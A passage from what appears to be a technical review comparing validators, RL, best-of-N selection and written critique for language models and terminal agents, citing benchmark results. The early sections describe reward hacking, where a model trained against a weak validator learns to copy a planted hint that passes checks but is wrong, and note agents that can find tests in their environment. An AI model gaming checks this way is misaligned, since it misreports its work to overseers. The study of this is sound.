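D measures how much the weight changes that favour errors differ from those that favour correct answers. D is never negative, so the second term always helps errors spread, and that term grows as errors become more common. Leakage is positive when learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also makes the model prefer errors to correct answers. Negative leakage slows the spread of errors.

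If a policy has one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, each with its own adjustable weight, leakage is −1 and D is 2, so the error's share grows only if it starts above half. A language model's answers all depend on the same weights, so errors can grow from a smaller starting share. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, when errors made up 10% of accepted answers at the start, correctness improved throughout. When they made up 30%, correctness rose and then fell. At 50%, it fell throughout.

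They also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The validator checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that got those two right and earlier digits wrong, so the model could pass by copying it. Before RL, they trained the model on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but accepted by the validator, and 40% were rejected.

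After 20 rounds of GRPO, the validator accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. If the model's answers before RL had matched the mix in its training examples, resampling until the validator accepted one would have been right half of the time, far more often than the model was after RL. The test was designed to make this failure possible, with a planted error as common as the correct answer from the start. The result therefore shows that RL can fail this badly, but not how often it does.

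### Finding the errors

A rising reward can't reveal this problem. Moya and colleagues prove that if training uses only the validator's verdicts, its records look the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. No monitor can therefore distinguish the two cases from those records alone, even with more verdicts from the same validator. Selection has a similar limitation, because the share of answers that a validator accepts doesn't show how many of them are wrong.

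Correcting for the validator's mistakes requires information about correctness from another source. Moya and colleagues audited accepted answers to find out whether they were really correct. During RL, they used the audits to lower the probability of known errors, and adjusted the strength of this correction so that it did not slow the rise in acceptance. The digit model reached 97.2% correctness when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The audit labels in this test were always right, but human checks of harder tasks may not be. A developer who uses selection could also train the validator on the audit labels.

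Yoshiyama and colleagues took no reward from the target problem's weak validator, so its errors couldn't affect training. Instead, one copy of Qwen3-8B writes related practice problems and a program that solves each one. Running that program on test inputs gives the expected outputs, and a second copy learns by RL to pass these tests before attempting the target problem.

This method gave the best average result at every validator strength, and its accuracy hardly changed between the weakest and the strongest. With no validator, it raised the share of correct programs by 35 percentage points. The result supports RL with a better source of reward, but it doesn't test how well RL works with a weak one. The method also needs a lot of compute, since its 50 training steps use 19,200 practice attempts for each target problem, although most of the improvement came in the first ten steps.

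It also depends on the base model's coverage. On the nine problems that the base model solved in at most 10% of attempts, RL on practice problems brought almost no improvement. With the strongest validators, RL did slightly worse than filtering the base model's programs, because those validators could still recognise a rare correct program.

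## On long agent tasks, should the feedback model check the work or do it?

If the feedback model is much stronger than the policy, it should usually do the task itself. On the command-line tasks that Suvarna and colleagues used, GLM-5.2 solved more by doing the tasks itself than by picking among a smaller model's attempts, and picking probably took more computation. A validator makes more sense when it is no better at the task than the policy, or when it is so small that its checks take almost no computation.

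### Why long runs are hard to check

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps. At each step, the model writes a command, a program called a harness executes it, and the model reads the output before deciding what to do next. The validator has to judge the whole run, which is the full record of commands and outputs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs. Those on terminal tasks, where the agent works on a command line, averaged 33 steps, and the longest took 200.

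A run contains evidence that a written solution to a mathematics problem lacks, such as error messages and test results that the agent didn't write. But it is easy to misread, because one mistake often leads to others. Human annotators labelled the steps in these runs as correct or incorrect. On terminal tasks, a step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. A failed run can therefore contain many faulty steps that all result from one bad decision. More than four in five failed runs still ended on a step that looked correct.

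Rahman and colleagues asked six large models to find the first mistake in each faulty run. The best of them picked the exact step in 32.3% of terminal runs and 26.8% of software-repair runs. When the models had to decide whether a run contained any mistake, their best F1 scores were only slightly higher than those of a judge that called every run faulty. F1 combines the share of faulty runs caught with the share of alarms that were right. The best scores were 88.2% on terminal runs and 69.9% on software-repair runs, while the judge would have scored 85.7% and 67.5%, because most of the terminal runs and half of the software runs were faulty. GPT-5.5 caught 98% of the faulty terminal runs, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 144 of the 180 correct ones.

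Overly low scores matter less when the validator is picking among runs, because a validator that scores every run too low can still rank the right one highest, unless it gives most runs the same low score.

Each attempt also takes a lot of compute, because it needs its own copy of the computer environment and dozens of calls to the model. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of terminal tasks on which Gemini-3-Flash-Preview processed an average of 446,000 tokens per attempt, summed over all its turns.

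For an ordinary request, such as configuring a server, a model would often have to write the tests, and even a strong model may write poor ones. Ivison and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write about 14,600 tasks with tests, then had GPT-5.6 Sol review them. It classified 76.4% of the tests as too weak to show that the agent had done the task. In another 10.9% of the tasks, the agent could find the answer or the tests in its environment.

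### One large-model run against 32 small-model runs

Suvarna and colleagues compared having the feedback model check the work with having it do the work. They used two benchmarks, TBLite, which is the set of 100 command-line tasks used in the worked example of gap recovered, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 harder tasks. Qwen3.5-9B attempted every task 32 times, each time in a fresh environment.

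The validator read a text log of each attempt, without the agent's private reasoning. Its instructions were to ignore the agent's claims of success unless the log supported them. It wrote an analysis of up to 300 words and scored the attempt between 0 and 1. The system then picked the attempt with the highest score. If a log was longer than 48,000 tokens on TBLite or 128,000 on Terminal-Bench, the validator saw only the beginning and end, with three quarters of the space going to the end.

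Here are the percentages of tasks solved. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B that Ivison and colleagues trained with RL.

| Method | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One run by Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0 | 21.6 |
| One run by Tmax-9B | 55.1 | 31.5 |
| 32 Qwen3.5-9B runs, Qwen3.5-9B picks | 54.2 | 35.8 |
| 32 Qwen3.5-9B runs, Tmax-9B picks | 55.4 | 37.2 |
| 32 Qwen3.5-9B runs, GLM-5.2 picks | 64.6 | 44.0 |
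| 32 Qwen3.5-9B runs, perfect validator | 85.0 | 56.2 |
| One run by GLM-5.2 | 72.8 | 62.3 |

GLM-5.2 scored higher when it did the tasks itself than when it chose among Qwen3.5-9B's runs, by 8 points on TBLite and 18 on Terminal-Bench. On TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B solved 85% of the tasks in at least one run, so a better validator could have beaten GLM-5.2's single run. On Terminal-Bench, even a perfect validator would have scored 6 points below GLM-5.2, because Qwen3.5-9B never solved 44% of the tasks.

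Two tasks from Terminal-Bench show both problems. On one, registering a machine-learning model, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once in 32 attempts. As its own validator, it scored 31 of the 32 as successes, so the run it chose was correct only 3% of the time. GLM-5.2 chose the one successful run every time, and when it did the task itself, it succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts. On the other task, about a server that checks access tokens, Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32.

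The experiment may understate how well GLM-5.2 does the tasks. In a smaller test with three attempts per task, it solved 79.7% of TBLite with the main experiment's harness. It solved 84.2% with Terminus-2, a harness that makes the model type into a live terminal. That is almost the share a perfect validator would get by choosing among the 32 small-model runs. The smaller models did worse with Terminus-2 than with the main harness, so the best harness for the policy isn't always the best for the model that might replace it.

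The result may also understate how well GLM-5.2 could check the work. A validator with access to the finished environment could open the files, start the server and run tests, which would catch faults that never appeared in the log. Suvarna and colleagues suggest this as future work. It would also make checking more like doing the task, since the validator would become an agent and need many steps of its own.

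### What RL did for the same small model

This is also a comparison with RL, because Ivison and colleagues trained Tmax-9B by applying RL to Qwen3.5-9B, with no further training on worked examples beforehand. The reward came only from tests on the final state of the environment. They used DPPO without a KL penalty. DPPO is a variant of GRPO that leaves out tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the software that generates the runs and the software that updates the weights. Each update used 32 attempts at each of eight tasks, with up to 64 commands per attempt.

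In the Tmax team's own tests, RL raised accuracy from 49.4% to 65.6% on TBLite and from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The team chose the checkpoint by its TBLite score, which biases the TBLite result upward. Suvarna and colleagues measured a smaller gain on TBLite (13 points) and a similar one on Terminal-Bench (10 points). The two teams used different computing set-ups and context lengths, and Suvarna and colleagues may have tested an earlier version of Tmax-9B.

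On TBLite, one run by the RL-trained Tmax-9B scored about the same as the base model choosing among 32 of its own runs. The 0.9-point difference is less than one task. On Terminal-Bench, the base model choosing among its own runs scored 4 points higher than Tmax-9B. When GLM-5.2 chose among the base model's runs instead, the lead over Tmax-9B was 9.5 points on TBLite and 12.5 on Terminal-Bench.

The two methods used different feedback. Tmax-9B learned from tests on thousands of other tasks, while the validators were general models that had to judge each new run from its log. GLM-5.2 also contributed knowledge that neither small model had. The fairest of these comparisons is probably the one in which Qwen3.5-9B validates itself, because it adds no outside knowledge at inference time. In that comparison, RL and selection perform about equally well.

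RL made the model much better at doing the tasks but hardly better at checking them. As a validator for the same runs, Tmax-9B beat Qwen3.5-9B by only 1.2 points on TBLite and 1.4 on Terminal-Bench. This is unsurprising, since the reward depended on the agent's results, not on how well it judged finished runs.

RL's effect on the range of tasks the model could solve is less clear. With 32 attempts and a perfect validator, Tmax-9B solved 84.0% of TBLite, one task fewer than its base model. On Terminal-Bench, the harder benchmark, it solved 61.8% and the base model solved 56.2%, a difference of five tasks. The Terminal-Bench result fits the studies in which RL raised pass@k on hard problems, though five tasks are weak evidence.

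RL also improved performance on tasks outside its training set. Ivison and colleagues report a rise from 46.2% to 55.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. With the larger Qwen3.6-27B, however, the same recipe raised accuracy by only 3 points on TBLite and by 0.3 on Terminal-Bench, which is within the margin of error. They think the newer model was already too good to gain much.

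The weak tests that GPT-5.6 Sol found allow a rough estimate of how much validator errors weaken RL on agent tasks. Ivison and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the tasks both before and after GPT-5.6 Sol repaired them. With the unrepaired tasks, RL raised the model's score to 59.8% on TBLite, about two thirds of the gain it made with the repaired tasks, and to 27.3% on Terminal-Bench, three quarters of the gain. Tests that were mostly too weak therefore reduced RL's gains but did not turn them into losses, as the planted errors did in the digit experiment by Moya and colleagues. The repair also fixed other faults and removed about 1,000 tasks, so weak tests may not explain the whole difference.

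The feedback didn't have to come from a stronger model either. When Qwen3.5-9B wrote and repaired 3,100 tasks and their tests by itself, RL on those tasks still reached 62.0% on TBLite and 27.3% on Terminal-Bench. Ivison and colleagues suggest that setting up a problem is often easier than solving it. For example, a model can create a sudoku by removing numbers from a finished grid without being good at solving sudoku.

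RL used far more attempts than a single task would justify. A full-length run of 500 updates with 256 attempts each uses 128,000 attempts. About 40% of the groups had no successful attempt and gave no learning signal, so the system probably generated over 210,000. A quarter of the machines updated the weights while the rest generated attempts, which brings the total to the equivalent of about 280,000 attempts. Best-of-32 needs 31 more attempts per task than Tmax-9B, so RL would break even after about 9,200 tasks, or sooner if the compute for checking is included.

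### Different validators for different policies

Suvarna and colleagues also let each of the three models pick among 32 runs by Tmax-9B and by GLM-5.2. They report how much of the gap each validator recovered, from which the accuracies follow. These are the results on TBLite, rounded to whole percentages:

| Runs written by | One run | Qwen3.5-9B picks | Tmax-9B picks | GLM-5.2 picks | Perfect validator |
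|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42 | 54 | 55 | 65 | 85 |
| Tmax-9B | 55 | 61 | 62 | 76 | 84 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73 | 79 | 79 | 87 | 92 |

The bottom row is the strongest evidence that a weak validator can help a policy that is much better at the task. Qwen3.5-9B solves 42% of these tasks, yet its choices raised GLM-5.2's success rate from 73% to 79%. The validator only needs to notice some of the policy's failures, and an error message in the log may be enough for that.

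With GLM-5.2 as the validator, the RL-trained model reached 76%, which is 3 points more than GLM-5.2 achieved in one run. This is the only case in the table where checking a smaller model's work beat doing the task once, but the lead disappears if GLM-5.2's true accuracy is nearer to the 79.7% from the smaller test. On Terminal-Bench, the same combination reached only about 47%, compared with 62% for one run by GLM-5.2.

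The share of the gap recovered also depends on which model produced the runs. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 recovered 53% of the gap on Qwen3.5-9B's runs, 72% on Tmax-9B's and 74% on its own. On Terminal-Bench, it recovered more on Qwen3.5-9B's runs (65%) than on either of the others (52% each). A validator's score on one model's runs is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do after RL changes the policy.

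On TBLite, most of the gain from more runs came within the first eight. On Terminal-Bench, accuracy kept rising up to 32 runs, and GLM-5.2's lead over Tmax-9B as a validator grew from 3.3 points with eight runs to 6.8 with 32.

### Finer scores from a general model

Prompted validators miss good runs partly because they give too many runs the same score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* measures this on pairs of terminal runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. When the judge printed a whole number, 26.7% of the pairs tied. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, removed the ties.

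The method applies this average three times over. It uses a scale of 20 grades, reads each pair of runs several times, and judges three criteria separately. For software these are whether the run met every requirement, whether the output has the right form, and whether the log is free of signs of failure. The score of a run is

score = average over criteria and readings of Σ (probability of a grade × value of that grade)

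where the sum covers the 20 grades. The prompt uses letters for the grades, because a number such as 17 may take more than one token, which would make its probability harder to read off.

One pair of runs shows a benefit and a limit of the finer score. The task was to make a slow database query faster without changing its results. Both agents wrote a faster query, but only one confirmed on the original database that the results were the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the runs 100 times.

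| Scoring method | Correct run higher | Tie | Wrong run higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed score from 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Average over 5 grades | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Average over 20 grades | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The printed score would have been right about 56 times in 100 if ties had been broken at random. The finer scores raised this to 69 and then 77, a real improvement but a smaller one than from 12 to 77. Over many pairs, moving to 20 grades raised the share that the validator ordered correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%. Using sixteen readings instead of one raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Combining the three criteria gave 78.3%, while no single criterion gave more than 76.4%.

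To choose among more than two runs, the system turns each pair of scores into a fractional win, using the same formula that reward models use for people's preferences. If A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.6, A gets 0.57 of a win and B gets 0.43. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so even the largest possible lead gives A only 0.73 of a win, which keeps one lopsided comparison from deciding the result.

Comparing every pair among 20 runs takes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 comparisons. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* uses a tournament that needs fewer. The system arranges the runs in a random ring and compares each one with its two neighbours, which takes 20 comparisons. Each run appears once in the first position and once in the second, so a preference for either position tends to cancel out. The three runs with the best results so far become pivots. The system then compares each of the other 17 runs with each pivot, and the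 pivots with each other:

20 + 3 × 17 + 3 = 74 comparisons

The method picks the run with the highest average share of wins. It uses most of its comparisons on runs that might be the best, and skips comparisons between two runs that did badly in the ring. It doesn't save any comparisons on small pools. With five runs and two pivots, the formula gives 12 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 10.

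Each comparison is costly. With three criteria and the main experiments' eight readings per criterion, one comparison takes 24 calls to the validator, each covering two full logs. A pool of five runs needs about 240 calls, and a pool of 20 needs almost 1,800. This is affordable only if the validator is much cheaper per token than the policy.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.5 attempted each task five times and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the validator, picked one run. This raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.5%, a gain of about three tasks out of 89. Perfect picks would have reached 92.1%, so the validator closed 38% of the gap. On MedAgentBench, where agents work with simulated patient records, picking one of five Claude Opus 4.8 runs raised accuracy from 70.2% to 73.3%.

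For SWE-bench Verified, the pool had one run each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The validator raised accuracy from an average of 76.1% to 78.2%, closing 25% of the gap to the 84.4% ceiling. Always taking the run by Claude Opus 4.5 would have given 76.8% without a validator. The validator therefore beat the best single model by 1.4 points, or seven problems out of 500, and this required three runs and all the checks. This pool also can't be used to measure how much selection adds to one policy, since choosing a run meant choosing a model as well.

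The same scores might reduce the compute used for sampling if they could identify a failing run before it ends. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* scored unfinished runs after each step and measured how steadily the score rose. The rank correlation between the score and the step number was 0.85 for successful runs and 0.77 for failed ones. Because scores also tend to rise during failed runs, a steady rise alone would be a poor reason to let a run continue.

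### A small validator trained to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter validator, Scout, to judge every step of a run. They had step labels for terminal and software runs but no explanations, so they gave Gemini 3 Flash the labels and had it write an analysis of each run. They kept only analyses whose verdicts matched the labels. They first trained Scout to write such analyses using 1,904 runs, then trained it with RL on the same runs.

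The reward had to prevent an easy way out. Most steps in most runs are correct, so a validator that approves everything looks accurate. Averaging its accuracy on correct steps (100%) and on wrong steps (0%) would still give it half marks. Rahman and colleagues multiplied the two instead. For a faulty run,

reward = 0.7 × (share of correct steps accepted × share of wrong steps caught) + 0.3 if the verdict on the whole run is right

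Suppose a run has 27 correct steps and 3 wrong ones. If Scout accepts 24 of the correct steps and catches 2 of the wrong ones, the product is 0.59 and the reward is 0.71. Approving all 30 steps earns zero from both parts of the reward. The second part matters early in training, when Scout may not yet catch any wrong steps, which would make the product zero for every analysis in a group.

Scout picks among runs by scoring each one with the probability it gives to "Yes", as GenRM does. Rahman and colleagues compared Scout with two much larger models that they prompted to validate but did not train for it. All three chose from the same runs, which came from an earlier release of *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

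| What picks the run | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Scout | 90.2 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 80.9 | 77.4 |

For comparison, one run by Claude Opus 4.6 solved 81.8% and 75.6%. These scores may not match the average of the runs in the pool, so the gain from selection is uncertain. The comparison between validators is more certain. Scout leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by about five tasks on Terminal-Bench, but leads Gemini 3.0 Flash by only three problems out of 500 on SWE-bench.

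The terminal result may overstate how well Scout picks among runs, because its training runs came from versions of the same two benchmarks and it may have learned about some of the test tasks. For the test of finding mistakes, Rahman and colleagues kept a separate set of runs that didn't overlap with the training data. BixBench, a set of data-analysis tasks in biology that Scout had never trained on, is a cleaner test of selection. Picking among 16 runs there raised accuracy from 50.1% to 53.2%. The gain is much smaller than on terminal tasks, but Scout is small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

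Step labels are expensive, as they were for Lightman and colleagues' mathematics validator. Two people had to independently find the first mistake in each long run, with a third to settle disagreements. A developer with few labelled runs may have to start with a prompted validator, though Scout suggests that fewer than 2,000 labelled runs can help more than a much larger model.

### When the stronger model should take over

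The computation for each option depends on how many parameters a model uses per token. Qwen3.5-9B uses 9 billion. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion but uses only 40 billion per token, so a run of the same length takes about 4.4 times as much computation. Thirty-two runs by Qwen3.5-9B therefore take about as much computation as seven by GLM-5.2. If GLM-5.2 needs a quarter as much computation to check a log as to do the task, checking all 32 logs takes as much as another eight runs. Generating and checking the 32 runs would then take about 15 times as much computation as having GLM-5.2 do the task once, and would solve fewer tasks.

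Let s be the cost of a run by the small model, c the cost of a check and b the cost of a run by the strong model. Picking among N runs is cheaper only if

N × (s + c) < b

With b = 1, s = 0.225 and c = 0.25, N can be at most 2, or 4 if checks were free. GLM-5.2 solved 64.6% of TBLite when it picked among 32 runs, so it is very unlikely to reach its own 72.8% by picking among two or four.

A somewhat larger policy can also replace a lot of selection. In Ivison and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6-27B solved 43.6% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in one run, without their RL. Using GLM-5.2 to pick among 32 runs of Qwen3.5-9B gave 44.0%. The 27B model takes three times as much computation per token as the 9B model, whereas generating 32 runs and picking among them takes more than 32 times as much computation as one run of the 9B model. The two results come from different teams, but the comparison is reasonable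 because the teams measured similar accuracy for Qwen3.5-9B, 20.5% and 21.6%.

These calculations leave out memory and access. GLM-5.2's 744 billion parameters don't fit in a laptop's memory, and a user may want the agent to work offline or keep its files on the device. In those cases, a large model on a remote server can't do or validate the work, but a small validator such as Scout can validate it. So can the policy itself, which gained 12 to 14 points in Suvarna and colleagues' tests by picking among its own runs.

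A developer who already uses the strongest available model can't hand the task to a stronger one. In this situation, feedback from Gemini 2.5 Flash improved GPT-5.5's results. The extra accuracy requires several full runs per task, so it is worthwhile mainly when a failure costs much more than a run.

Between these cases, a cheap validator can decide which tasks the strong model should do. Suppose a small RL-trained agent solves 55% of tasks, and a validator accepts 80% of its correct runs and 20% of its wrong ones. The system returns the accepted runs, which cover 53% of the tasks, and sends the other 47% to a strong model. If the strong model solves 60% of those, which are harder than average, the system as a whole solves

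0.55 × 0.8 + 0.47 × 0.6 ≈ 72%

This roughly matches what GLM-5.2 achieves on TBLite by doing every task. With a validator one tenth the size of the strong model, the computation per task is 72% of a strong-model run: 22.5% for the small agent's run, 2.5% for the check and 47% for the strong model. If the strong model did the checking, the check would take 25% and the total would rise to 95%, so the system would save only about 5%.

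The small agent can't make this decision in advance by estimating its own chances of success. Before starting, Qwen3.5-9B predicted that it would solve about 80% of the TBLite tasks, but it solved 42%. It estimated an 88% chance of solving the access-token server task, which it failed 32 times. Tmax-9B overestimated its success rate by 22 points and GLM-5.2 by 13. A validator judges the finished run, so it can use evidence that didn't exist when the agent made its forecast.

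## Does written feedback work better than picking among attempts?

Written feedback can lead to a correct answer even when every attempt was wrong, which picking can't do. Whether it is also a better use of computation depends mainly on the source of the criticism. An exact checker or a stronger model helps most, while in early tests, models that criticised their own answers often made them worse. Training on the same criticism has made models' first answers much better on puzzles and slightly better on mathematics.

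### Draft, criticism, revision and a rule for stopping

The policy writes a draft. A critic reads the question and the draft and writes down what is wrong. The policy then uses the question, the draft and the criticism to write a new answer. These steps repeat until the critic finds no more faults, a checker accepts the answer, or the system reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, partway through RL training, had to find the largest possible sum of the cubes of 1,970 positive whole numbers that add up to 2,007. The best choice is 1,969 ones and one 38, which gives 1,969 + 54,872 = 56,841. Llama chose these numbers but added wrongly and answered 59,110. The critic, the much larger Qwen3-235B, wrote that the method was right but the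 addition was wrong, and gave the correct sum. Llama then revised its answer to 56,841.

A score would have marked this draft wrong without showing that only the last step needed fixing. But the critic also stated the answer, so part of the improvement came from the larger model doing the sum.

Revision can also spoil a correct draft. Let p be the chance that the draft is correct, r the chance that revision corrects a wrong draft, and s the chance that it spoils a correct one. Then

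accuracy after revision = p + (1 − p) × r − p × s

Suppose feedback leads the model to fix 30% of its wrong drafts (r) and spoil 5% of its correct ones (s). A model that is right 30% of the time improves to 49.5%, while one that is right 90% of the time drops to 88.5%. For the same r, a more accurate model needs a lower s to benefit from feedback.

If an exact checker ends the loop as soon as an answer is correct, s is zero because no correct answer gets revised. The system could also discard a failed draft and sample again, so revision is worthwhile only if it beats fresh attempts that use the same amount of computation. Suppose a fresh attempt has a 30% chance of solving the question, and writing a criticism or a revision takes as much computation as writing a draft. One round of criticism and revision then takes as much computation as two fresh attempts, which have a 51% chance of including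 a correct answer, so r, the chance that revision fixes the failed draft, would have to be above 51%. If the model never solves a question by itself, any r above zero is an improvement.

### Early tests of self-criticism and outside checks

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues asked models to review and revise their own answers without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. When 95.5% of the first answers are correct, getting one in 20 of those wrong on revision lowers accuracy more than correcting every wrong answer would raise it.

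Some earlier papers had reported improvements from self-correction because they used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model never revised a correct draft. Huang, Chen and colleagues also found that a majority vote did better than a debate between several copies of a model when both used the same number of answers.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared GPT-4's checks of its own work with those of an exact checker. The tasks included planning problems, where a program can test whether a sequence of actions reaches the goal. GPT-4's own criticism generally made the results worse, while the exact checker brought large gains. Most of these gains remained when the system only told GPT-4 to try again, without explaining the error. So the checker helped mainly by rejecting wrong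 answers, as it would in ordinary resampling.

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repairing programs with spending the same budget on fresh ones. A model wrote a program, saw which test it failed, explained the fault and tried to repair it. The gains from repair were often small and sometimes absent. Explanations from a stronger model helped more. When human programmers explained the faults in GPT-4's programs, the number of successful repairs rose by more than half. The model's ability to work out why a program failed limited the repairs.

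The models in these three studies predate the widespread use of RL to train models to reason at length, so the results are a poor guide to how well current models can criticise themselves. Studies still need the two controls, an honest stop rule and an equal number of fresh attempts.

### When good criticism is not enough

Written feedback helps only if the policy uses it, so a better critic doesn't solve the whole problem. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested this with a critic that had access to the correct answers. Models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking could revise their answers over several rounds of its feedback. Their accuracy rose but levelled off well before they had corrected all the errors the critic explained. Sampling more randomly and banning earlier wrong answers helped, but did not remove the shortfall.

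Song and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which the same critic helped a lot on one task and not at all on another. One criticism from Qwen3-235B raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH500 from 37.6% to 58.3%. When the task was to find the shortest path through a small grid with obstacles, Llama solved 3.4% of the puzzles both before and after a criticism.

### Adding repaired answers to the pool

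*LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) combines revision with picking. A model judges each attempt against a list of requirements, marking a requirement "unknown" when evidence is missing. The method returns the best attempt if it scores at least 0.5 and fewer than three judgements of essential requirements are unresolved. Otherwise, the model writes a repair of the best attempt, a repair of the runner-up and a solution that takes a new approach. Programs must compile and pass the public tests to remain candidates. The model then chooses among the new answers and the original best attempt.

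The method keeps the original winner, which protects against bad revisions in a way the 2023 self-correction loops did not. Tomihari and Ichikawa tested it with Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B on eight benchmarks, using the same model to write, judge and repair. Final accuracy was at least as high as that of a single attempt in all 16 model-benchmark combinations. The method did better than picking from the original attempts with the tournament in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* in nine combinations, equally well in four and worse in three.

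Tomihari and Ichikawa give the most detailed results for LiveCodeBench, with 1,055 programming problems and five initial attempts at each. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Method | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 83.2 | 78.1 |
| Picking from five attempts | 87.6 | 78.6 |
| Picking, repairing and picking again | 88.9 | 79.5 |
| Perfect validator on the five attempts | 88.9 | 79.6 |

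All five of Gemma's attempts failed on 117 problems, and the method solved 18 of these. The method also returned a wrong program on 18 problems where at least one of the five attempts was correct, so its total equals that of a perfect validator. With Qwen, all five attempts failed on 215 problems, and the method solved 7 of them.

These recoveries show that revision can exceed pass@N, but they don't show that the criticism was responsible. Tomihari and Ichikawa didn't test whether spending the extra computation on fresh attempts would work as well. With three new programs per problem, a success rate of 5.4% per program would be enough to recover 15% of Gemma's failures, provided that the model always picked the correct one. Fresh attempts might well have reached that rate. The repaired answers could also be up to 8,192 tokens long, twice the limit for the first attempts, so some may have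 succeeded because the model had room to finish.

### Olympiad proofs

The strongest result for a model criticising its own work comes from mathematical proofs. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, 2025) applies this approach to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model writes a proof and then tries to improve it. Given different instructions, the same model checks the proof step by step and lists its faults, separating critical errors from steps that lack justification. It can review this list to remove mistaken complaints before it corrects the proof and checks it again. The system accepts a proof that passes five checks in a row and gives up if serious faults remain after ten rounds.

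Requiring a proof to pass several checks makes a fallible critic much stricter. If a flawed proof has a 30% chance of passing each check and the checks are independent, it passes five in a row only 0.24% of the time. A correct proof that passes 90% of checks gets through 59% of the time, so the system may need several runs to accept one. In practice, the same model will often miss the same flaw again, so flawed proofs get through more often than they would if the checks were independent.

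The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. Picking the best of 32 solutions had given these models scores of 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%. The gap is large, and revision suits proofs because a proof based on a good idea may be missing only one step. But the comparison covers only six problems and did not give both methods the same amount of computation, since each pipeline run can include many rounds of checking and correction.

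The developers had already used RL to train these models to reason, so the pipeline shows what criticism can add after RL, not how the two compare. A base model without that training might not find or repair such flaws.

### Training on the criticism

Song and colleagues wanted a policy to benefit from criticism in training and then answer well without it. They compared two methods against plain RL, all starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In both methods, the policy writes a draft, Qwen3-235B criticises it, and the policy revises the draft.

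Self-distillation trains the policy to give the revised answer when it sees only the question. Each revised answer is weighted by its reward minus the average reward of the first drafts. If two of eight drafts are correct, a correct revision gets a weight of +0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25. GRPO would normally subtract the average reward of the revisions instead, but that often removes the training signal. If revisions are right 95% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight revisions will be entirely correct, and every weight in those groups would be zero even though the first drafts still need to improve.

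The other method, feedback modelling, adds to ordinary RL by training the policy to predict the critic's text. The policy therefore learns from every word of the criticism, even when the draft never led to a correct answer.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved. All the RL columns are for a single answer without criticism.

| Task | Base model | Base model after one criticism | Plain RL | RL with self-distillation | RL with feedback modelling |
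|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 11.9 | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest path | 3.4 | 3.4 | 38.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 58.3 | 55.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Knights and Knaves is a logic puzzle in which the solver has to work out who is lying. On this and the grid puzzle, training worked far better than one criticism at inference time. The trained model had seen 19,800 puzzles of the same type, so it could learn a general procedure. On MATH500, the base model with a criticism did slightly better than plain RL and slightly worse than RL on written feedback. When Song and colleagues trained on another set of mathematics problems, all the RL models stayed below 58.3%.

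That 58.3% is probably higher than the method would reach in ordinary use, because the default set-up ended the loop when the first draft was correct, which requires an answer key. The set-up also used a critic with about 22 billion parameters per token, compared with the policy's 8 billion, so a criticism as long as a draft would take nearly three times as much computation as the draft. Song and colleagues did not test how well the base model would do with several fresh attempts and a validator.

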